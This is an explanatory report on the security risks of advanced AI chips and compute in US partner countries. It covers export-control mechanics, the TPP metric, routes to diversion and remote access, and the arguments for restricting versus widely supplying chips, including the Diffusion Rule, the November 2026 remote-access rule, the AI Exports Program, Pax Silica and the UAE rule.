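# Security risks of advanced AI and chip capabilities in partner countries, and the controls proposed for them

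## How AI and chip capability in a partner country becomes a security risk

Advanced AI systems, and the chips used to train and run them, have both civilian and military uses. The United States is the leading state in this technology, holding most of it and setting the terms on which others get it. It trades the technology with partner countries, which it does business with or is allied to but does not control, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Singapore, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Some partners buy chips and house them in data centres, while others make the chips or the machines that produce them. In both cases, part of the technology is subject to another government's law, and the United States no longer decides alone who uses it or for what. Its main response so far has been export controls, which require sellers to get permission before sending certain goods abroad.

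### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. One example is the H100, an AI processor from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia advertises it for running chatbots and aligning DNA and protein sequences, but a weapons laboratory can run simulations on the same chip because the hardware does not restrict it to one purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, justified its chip controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It said AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all three. This is a general rationale and does not document a weapon built with an H100.

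An AI model that is good at finding flaws in computer code can help a company that writes hospital software find and repair a weakness. An intruder can use the same model to find that weakness and break in.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the file of numbers learned in training, can run the model, while a chip has to go through a port or an airport. This is part of why governments have concentrated on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for this focus: large training runs need physical sites that outsiders can detect because they draw a lot of power, sellers can withhold advanced chips from a buyer, and officials can count the operations a chip performs as a rough measure of AI capability.

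### Who holds each step of the supply chain

The AI supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners needed to print the finest circuits on silicon. Five firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold about 70 per cent of the wider equipment market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics preprint that compiles market shares for each layer of the AI industry.

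The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92 per cent, though that figure comes from a 2021 source and the share may have changed since. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC also does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of the fast memory that AI chips need.

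Chip design is mostly American. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the parts in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and the advanced silicon it tracks comes from TSMC. Estimates in Akimitsu's table put Nvidia's share of the AI processor market at about 86 per cent.

Server builders such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell then fit the chips into racks with thousands of cheaper parts. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), this work is done in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico, and is much harder to trace than the earlier steps. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Nvidia named Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors in its 2026 filing. The first two are Taiwanese, and Fabrinet does most of its manufacturing in Thailand.

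Resellers often buy finished servers from the server builder and sell them to the data centre. Reselling needs no rare machine, so a firm can do it from any trading centre. Akimitsu's table of the chip supply chain has no row for server assembly or resale. The supply chain is therefore measured best at the steps where a handful of firms make the goods, and worst where the goods change hands.

Data centres are built wherever there is land, power and a willing government, though three American cloud companies hold 63 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market. Model developers, at the end of the chain, are concentrated in China and the United States. Of the 164 notable new models in Epoch AI's count for 2025, which Akimitsu uses, Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. The count does not measure how capable each model was, but it shows how few partner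 countries build their own models.

No state controls the whole AI and chip supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American designers and cloud firms depend on Asian factories, which in turn depend on foreign equipment and materials. China has leverage further up the chain because it produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking. Akimitsu recounts that China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. The United States is strong in design, cloud services and models, but relies on partners for nearly every stage in between.

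### How US export control works

An American exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it.

Exporters use the Commerce Control List to classify an item. Each entry describes a class of goods in technical terms and gives the reason for controlling it. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. If an entry covers the item, the exporter checks whether sending it to the destination requires a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export.

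BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Groups D:1 and D:4 cover further countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns, including some American partners. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip licensing to all three groups, a total of 43 countries according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that this extension added the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam because BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted goods. A rule that BIS released in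 November 2026 adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

An export that needs a licence may still be approved. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the current policy for advanced chips. BIS presumes approval for applications for D:1 and D:4 countries and the UAE, and presumes denial for most applications for D:5 countries. It reviews applications for some lower-performance chips for China case by case. BIS treats a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China much as it treats a buyer in China, even if the company is located in a friendly country.

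BIS controls who receives the goods through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. In October 2023 it added 13 firms involved in AI and chips. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. Six weeks later it suspended that extension for a year, and the extension is scheduled to return on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

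The hardest thing to establish is what the recipient will do with the goods. Some uses need a licence whatever the destination, but only if the seller has "knowledge" of the use. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that since 1996 this has included not only certainty but also "awareness of a high probability" that something is so. Investigators may infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts in plain view, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

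For years BIS rarely used the full breadth of this definition. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software pleaded guilty and settled with BIS over sales to China, at a total cost of $140 million, and the BIS settlement depended on what the company had reason to know. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before it ships. One from May 2025 concerns a data centre, in any country, that trains AI models for a company headquartered in China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS may put a foreign firm on the Entity List for such training if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

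US export controls would reach few AI chips if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because the factories are in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that companies make abroad with US technology.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

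TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all its processing units. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the factor of 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

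Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. A footnote on an Nvidia data sheet explains the asterisk: the speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the zeros in its tables of numbers, and it halves without it. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is about 990 trillion. The calculation is then

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figure gives the same result, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Multiplying the advertised speed by 16 gives about 31,700, twice the legal value.

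The strictest part of entry 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Exports of chips that meet either test go through a licensing process and can be approved or refused. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered sales to China case by case for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200.

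TPP can also describe a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule, for instance, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. TPP measures a chip's maximum performance and doesn't show how the chip is used, so the figure is the same whether the chip is used for protein folding or for modelling a warhead.

### Five routes to harm

Ansari observes that chip export controls depend on three abilities that the controls do not provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale and for what, detecting when it passes through a third country, and keeping restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud. The lack of these abilities accounts for the first two routes below, while the other three do not depend on anyone evading a chip licence.

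1. Chips reach a rival by diversion, the unauthorized transfer of controlled goods from the declared buyer or country to another. A reseller or a shell company orders servers in its own name, takes delivery in a partner country and ships them on.
2. A rival rents the computing power. This is remote access: a company that may not buy the chips trains its models on them in a partner's data centre, and no controlled goods cross a border.
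3. Weights or manufacturing know-how pass to a rival. An intruder or an employee copies a model's weights, or an engineer takes a factory's methods to a competitor, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place.
4. The partner itself does the harm. Its government may use an AI system for repression or attack, or a developer there may publish the weights of a dangerous model, after which nobody can recall the copies.
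5. The partner changes sides, or its facility falls to seizure or attack. A new government may keep the chips and drop the promises that came with them, and a rival may occupy, sabotage or bomb a plant on which the leading state depends.

Renting was long the easiest of these to do legally. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule.

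If a partner country changes sides, its chip factories matter much more than its stock of chips, because the chips age while the factories keep making new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reflects this difference by letting members presume approval for chip sales to one another but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The particular concern is that a country could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection and then withdraw.

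The five routes call for different remedies, and part of the policy dispute arises because people have different routes in mind. Refusing to sell chips to a Gulf state prevents those chips from being diverted or rented by a rival, but it does not reduce the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan. Tighter security at a data centre helps against theft, but not against misuse by the host government.

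### The four positions

Most of the literature treats the United States as the leading state and China as the rival. This follows US policy, since BIS wrote its October 2022 controls to hold back China's military modernization. A partner country may see different dangers, because the United States is the state most able to cut off the supply of chips.

There are four positions on what to do. Some people want to keep the most advanced chips within a few countries, because nobody can divert, rent out or seize chips that were never shipped. Others want to supply chips widely. They argue that partners will get computing power from someone, and that the leading state keeps more influence if partners build on its technology rather than a rival's. A third group would sell to partners that accept conditions the seller can verify, such as inspections, limits on who may use the chips, and technical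 checks of the chips' location. Many partner governments instead want to build their own AI capability, so that no other state can switch it off.

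## The case for restricting supply to a small circle of countries

Supporters of restricting supply argue that the state that decides where advanced chips go has considerable influence over who can build the most dangerous AI systems, if those systems come only from very large training runs and each run needs tens of thousands of chips made by a handful of firms. Chips in the United States, or in an ally with similar laws and security services, stay within reach of courts and inspectors that the US government trusts. For data centres anywhere else, the US government relies on a foreign government's customs officers and a foreign operator's promises.

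Past training runs give the claim about compute reasonable support. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-class chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. This extrapolates a trend, though, and Belfield says the case would weaken if extra computing stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved so much that developers needed far fewer chips, or if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites.

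Supporters of restricting supply have different aims. The US government has mainly been concerned with rivals, above all China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took a similar position in April 2025 when it publicly backed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide chip-licensing scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with losing control of AI altogether. It favors regulating compute because officials can count it before training starts, while tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But it calls for the ability to halt training runs above a threshold everywhere, including in the United States. Restricting supply to a small circle of approved countries would do little to achieve that, since several of the developers most likely to cross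 such a threshold are American.

The idea that chips are safer at home also has a weak point, because the leading state can impose better security there but still has to do so. Belfield cites the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale for AI developers and reports that in 2024 no company met the third level, which is roughly what is needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

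### Chips and fissile material

The most developed version of the argument is based on nuclear policy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they keep access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a counterpart for chips, a "Secure Chips Agreement". Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified that they regulate frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. The circle could grow as more countries were certified.

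The supply of AI chips closely resembles that of nuclear technology and may be even easier to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, keeps a list of dual-use goods, and Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Like nuclear plants, large training sites are also expensive and easy to spot, and they require many specialised parts.

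The comparison between AI chips and plutonium is much weaker once the goods leave the factory. Inspectors can detect plutonium's radiation with instruments, but an H100 in a crate looks like other electronics. Banks, hospitals and universities have ordinary reasons to buy AI chips, whereas few businesses have reason to buy plutonium. A company can also use a chip from another continent and copy the finished model's weights as often as it likes, neither of which is possible with plutonium.

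The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and inspectors have used a working figure of eight kilograms for decades. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed compute threshold will go out of date, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test scores with less compute. However, another difference favours restricting chips, because a smuggled chip loses most of its value within a few years as faster ones appear, while plutonium lasts for millennia.

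The NPT was also a bargain that states chose to join. Belfield's scheme keeps that feature, because the agency would share benefits as well as inspect. The controls the United States has written, by contrast, are unilateral rules for other countries.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of these was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

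The rule first required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. It then loosened that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters there could buy chips for use within the group without a licence or a cap. According to JD Supra, the buyer in certain transactions had to certify that it would not pass the chips on outside the group, and renting out their capacity counted as passing them on. If a shipment took the total above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

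At the other end stood the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where the existing near-ban on advanced chips continued.

The remaining countries, well over a hundred, fell in between. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Small orders needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced processors.

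A large cloud company from the favoured group could avoid the caps if BIS approved it as a "universal validated end user", a status that covers many shipments with a single approval. It then had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power inside the favoured group, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s, for example, could put 250,000 of them in middle-group countries but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia, so it would have needed at least four such countries to use its whole allowance. The 7 per cent limit was meant to stop any single country outside the favoured group from becoming a major site of frontier training.

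The rule also required, for the first time, a licence to send certain model weights abroad. It covered closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers had not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the favoured group were largely exempt. The requirement could apply to an American developer that wanted to install its model in a data centre in the Gulf, but it could not prevent someone from stealing the weights.

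Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The caps therefore never took effect, so there is no practical evidence of whether they would have worked. The announcement also left exporters unsure which older duties survived. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to confirm that its 2023 licence requirement still covered the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

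### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, along with the control on model weights. It replaces country caps with two main controls, one on whom a data centre serves and one on where chips go. It also tightens the rules for foundries and chip designers.

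The data-centre control applies in every foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will judge applications case by case.

The drafters evidently expected operators to try to evade the rule by splitting up capacity or using intermediaries, because several provisions address these methods. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing capacity between two buildings, since the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work as a single pool. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if a customer with no Chinese owner rents the chips and trains a model for a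 Chinese company, the access counts as access for the Chinese company.

Sellers must therefore obtain the results of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who owns each of its customers and whether anyone in a covered country controls that customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

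Duties can also arise years after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur installs 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents half of them to a company from Shenzhen. The operator then needs a licence from BIS, even though the chips have not moved and even if somebody else imported them. Operators that served covered companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence by the deadline.

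The other control covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to or within these countries now need a licence whatever their use. BIS will consider the effect on US security, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the recipient, model, quantity and location of the chips each month. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries that now need licences for advanced chips, including the UAE, which keeps more favourable terms. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

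The choice of countries is based on trade patterns. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than would be expected from their economies, after the United States tightened its controls on China. Import figures alone are not enough to distinguish smuggling from renting, which was apparently legal at the time, or from ordinary local demand.

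### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals 758 H100s. To turn it into a training run, divide it by 16, the bit length of the numbers most commonly used in training, which gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Real training runs reach only part of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40 per cent. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

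7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a ninth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023. A tenant at the threshold would need a little over two years to match that figure, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled weights. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle for a company that wants to train a frontier model in one rented data centre.

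Less compute can still train a strong model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it trained V3, a model that drew worldwide attention, in 2.788 million hours of processor time on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A tenant with 758 of these chips, just under the threshold, could repeat the run in about 153 days without anyone needing a licence under the new control, and better algorithms will shorten that time. The calculation is also conservative, because some developers now train largely in 8 bits, which doubles an H100's speed.

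If there are more operators to rent from, a Chinese company might also be able to rent more computing power in total. The rule counts what one data centre, or one linked group, provides to covered companies, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. It would struggle to combine them into one training run without linking the sites, but it could use them for separate experiments or to run finished models. BIS can respond by writing to particular companies and requiring a licence, but it must first find out about the rentals. Using very small data centres would not necessarily avoid controls either, because BIS says that an older control already applies wherever covered companies use more than half of the computing power.

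Other gaps are deliberate or follow from export law. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier files a report. Chips inside the United States have never been exported, so the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents from an American site, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes. BIS has also been willing since January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China itself. The data-centre control makes sense as a limit on quiet, large-scale renting in third countries, but it does not cap China's total compute.

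### The doubt over legal authority

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer looks more like a service, as BIS advised in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

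Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the government control foreign adversaries' access to chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued the rule without it.

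Formally, the rule regulates the hardware rather than the service. When an operator starts serving covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country. This has a basis in BIS's existing regulations, which define such a transfer as a change in end use or end user. The 90-day deadline is harder to justify this way, because an operator that continues serving an existing customer has changed neither. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licences for those operators are supposed to lift.

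Since 2023, BIS rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered exports to a third country where a Chinese company would be the main remote user, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable, and BIS's own earlier advice gives grounds to contest them.

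### The burden, and the allies

The usual objection is that a worldwide licence system is too burdensome to run and drives away the countries it depends on. The history of the Diffusion Rule partly supports this. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in its favoured group, so Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, faced the same cap as countries with no American alliance. Allies had protested against the rule before the Trump administration dropped it.

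Supporters of restriction reply that the burden would fall on very few companies. Belfield expects international rules for frontier AI to concern five to ten of the largest firms, since no others can afford the training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a simple count of operations because it gives a clear trigger. The Diffusion Rule similarly let small orders through.

This works better for training than for renting. A frontier developer knows when it is planning an enormous run, but a server seller has to ask about a data centre's customers to find out whether a site in Jakarta, for example, has more than 12 million TPP for covered companies. It has to ask even if the total turns out to be below that threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle anybody to the information. The November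 2026 rule requires fewer licences than a worldwide requirement would, but it replaces some of them with paperwork for companies that will never need a licence.

Supporters reply that allies want chips badly enough to join a system that requires them to follow security rules in exchange. Anthropic wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule but let middle-group countries earn more chips by signing agreements with the United States, while cutting the number buyers in those countries could get without a licence. Belfield makes a similar case for the Secure Chips Agreement, but acknowledges that building such institutions could take decades, as it did with nuclear energy.

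BIS has added threats to the inducement. It intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule and will consider consequences including import restrictions, a lower standing in the export-control system, and Entity List entries for the companies involved. Both the threats and the inducement depend on partners having no comparable supplier. That is a reasonable assumption for the largest training clusters today, but a country that mainly wants to run existing models can manage with weaker chips, which are available from more suppliers.

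## The case for supplying partners widely

Supporters of wide supply expect partner countries to build data centres with or without American permission, since their companies and ministries want AI services and several of them have money and cheap electricity. In their view, Washington can influence only whose technology the data centres use. A partner that buys American chips, software and cloud services will go on needing the United States for years. Buying from China instead would help pay for China's next generation of chips and leave the United States with no say in how the data centre operates.

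This dependence has several sources. The owner of a data centre has to buy new chips every few years to keep up with competitors. Programmers write AI software for a particular make of chip, using tools such as Nvidia's CUDA, and have to rewrite and retest parts of it for another make. A bank that keeps its records with one cloud company has to do similar work to switch to another. Switching gets harder with time, so supporters want partners to start on American products.

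### Strategy and sales

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, its undersecretary Jeffery Kessler promised to pursue AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. William Kimmitt, who is responsible for international trade at the department, said in its *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the ...". The department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the aim as global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

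Companies that sell the technology make the same case. According to ABC News, Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that the Diffusion Rule could push some countries to buy from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that "they couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

The strategic argument and the commercial interest both favour more sales, but they differ in some cases. If a partner would have bought American chips anyway, the seller profits but Washington gains no new influence. If the buyer rents its chips to Chinese companies, the seller still profits, but America's rival gets the computing power. Nvidia also earns money whether a local firm or an American cloud company runs the chips, although Washington has far more control over the American company.

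Renting to Chinese companies has already caused trouble for Nvidia. Its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though this has not been established.

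A seller can be right despite its commercial interest, but the claim that restrictions drive partners to China was a prediction that went untested because the Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect. ABC News quotes the European Commission complaining that the rule gave EU countries "second-tier status". The Commission's spokesperson wanted the EU to be able to buy American chips without limits and did not threaten that it would buy Chinese ones.

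### The export programme

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order, is the main means of selling AI technology widely. It promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine everything a buyer needs to run AI. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists five layers: chips and servers, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or education.

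Groups of companies called consortia offer the packages. The U.S. Department of Commerce distinguishes "pre-set" consortia, which cover all five layers and make a standing offer to buyers worldwide, from "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a particular deal. Foreign companies may join unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control.

A proposal has to name a target country or region, identify the foreign competition there, and explain how the sale would serve the US national interest. Mondaq notes that the case is stronger where American involvement could keep a buyer from choosing a Chinese supplier, a criterion that comes directly from the dependence argument. The package must also meet a test of American content, which Commerce presumes it does if at least 51 per cent of its hardware by value is of US origin. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so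 whether a package reaches that threshold may depend largely on how Commerce values the American design work in them.

Selected consortia can get priority in export licensing, help with federal financing, and introductions to foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce had counted 78 applications by July 2026 (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November it chose 33 consortia (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the administration had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for super intelligence.

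Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, and warn against approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The list of winners gives some reason for this concern. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), and Microsoft and IBM had customers worldwide long before the programme existed. To show a strategic gain, Commerce would need examples of buyers who were leaning towards a Chinese supplier and changed their minds. The November selection came too early to provide any.

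### Pax Silica

The United States also needs things from its partners, including minerals, chipmaking machines and factories. The State Department's Pax Silica initiative tries to organise trade in both directions. Seven countries signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. Twenty-five countries and the European Union had signed by the end of July. The Netherlands takes part without having signed, and Taiwan is an observer.

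The initiative covers the supply chain from mines to data centres and aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", which mainly means dependence on China. The declaration is not binding, so it does not oblige the United States to sell chips or the other members to refuse Chinese ones. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the rival body that China has promoted.

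Membership does not guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore was among the first seven signatories, but eleven months later the risk of diversion led BIS to start requiring licences for advanced chips going there. Partners also do not accept every American request. In May 2026 a Philippine official said that the United States had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under US law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, denied seeking immunity.

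### The UAE rule

The UAE has received the most generous terms of any Gulf state. BIS moved it from Country Group D:4, the missile-technology group, to A:5, which contains close allies such as Japan and Germany. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July and was effective from 10 July.

BIS's reasons are mostly about the wider alliance. It cites cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, Emirati help during the US military operation Epic Fury, and Emirati investment in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion without giving a source. It also says the UAE has become a regional leader in export control and that a BIS officer stationed there works with local authorities against illicit buyers. BIS mentions a May 2025 US–UAE agreement on AI, but it does not argue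 in the rule that selling chips will keep the UAE dependent.

When the UAE moved to A:5, BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only approved recipients, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains. Some of those recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that covers some military goods, satellites, and equipment for oil production and nuclear power.

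| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None set |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | – |
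| Other companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | – |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so the defence ministry can import H100s without a licence but the state oil company cannot. Every end user must also be on the approved list, so an approved company cannot use the exemption to order chips for an unapproved one. Resellers and other intermediaries do not have to be on the list.

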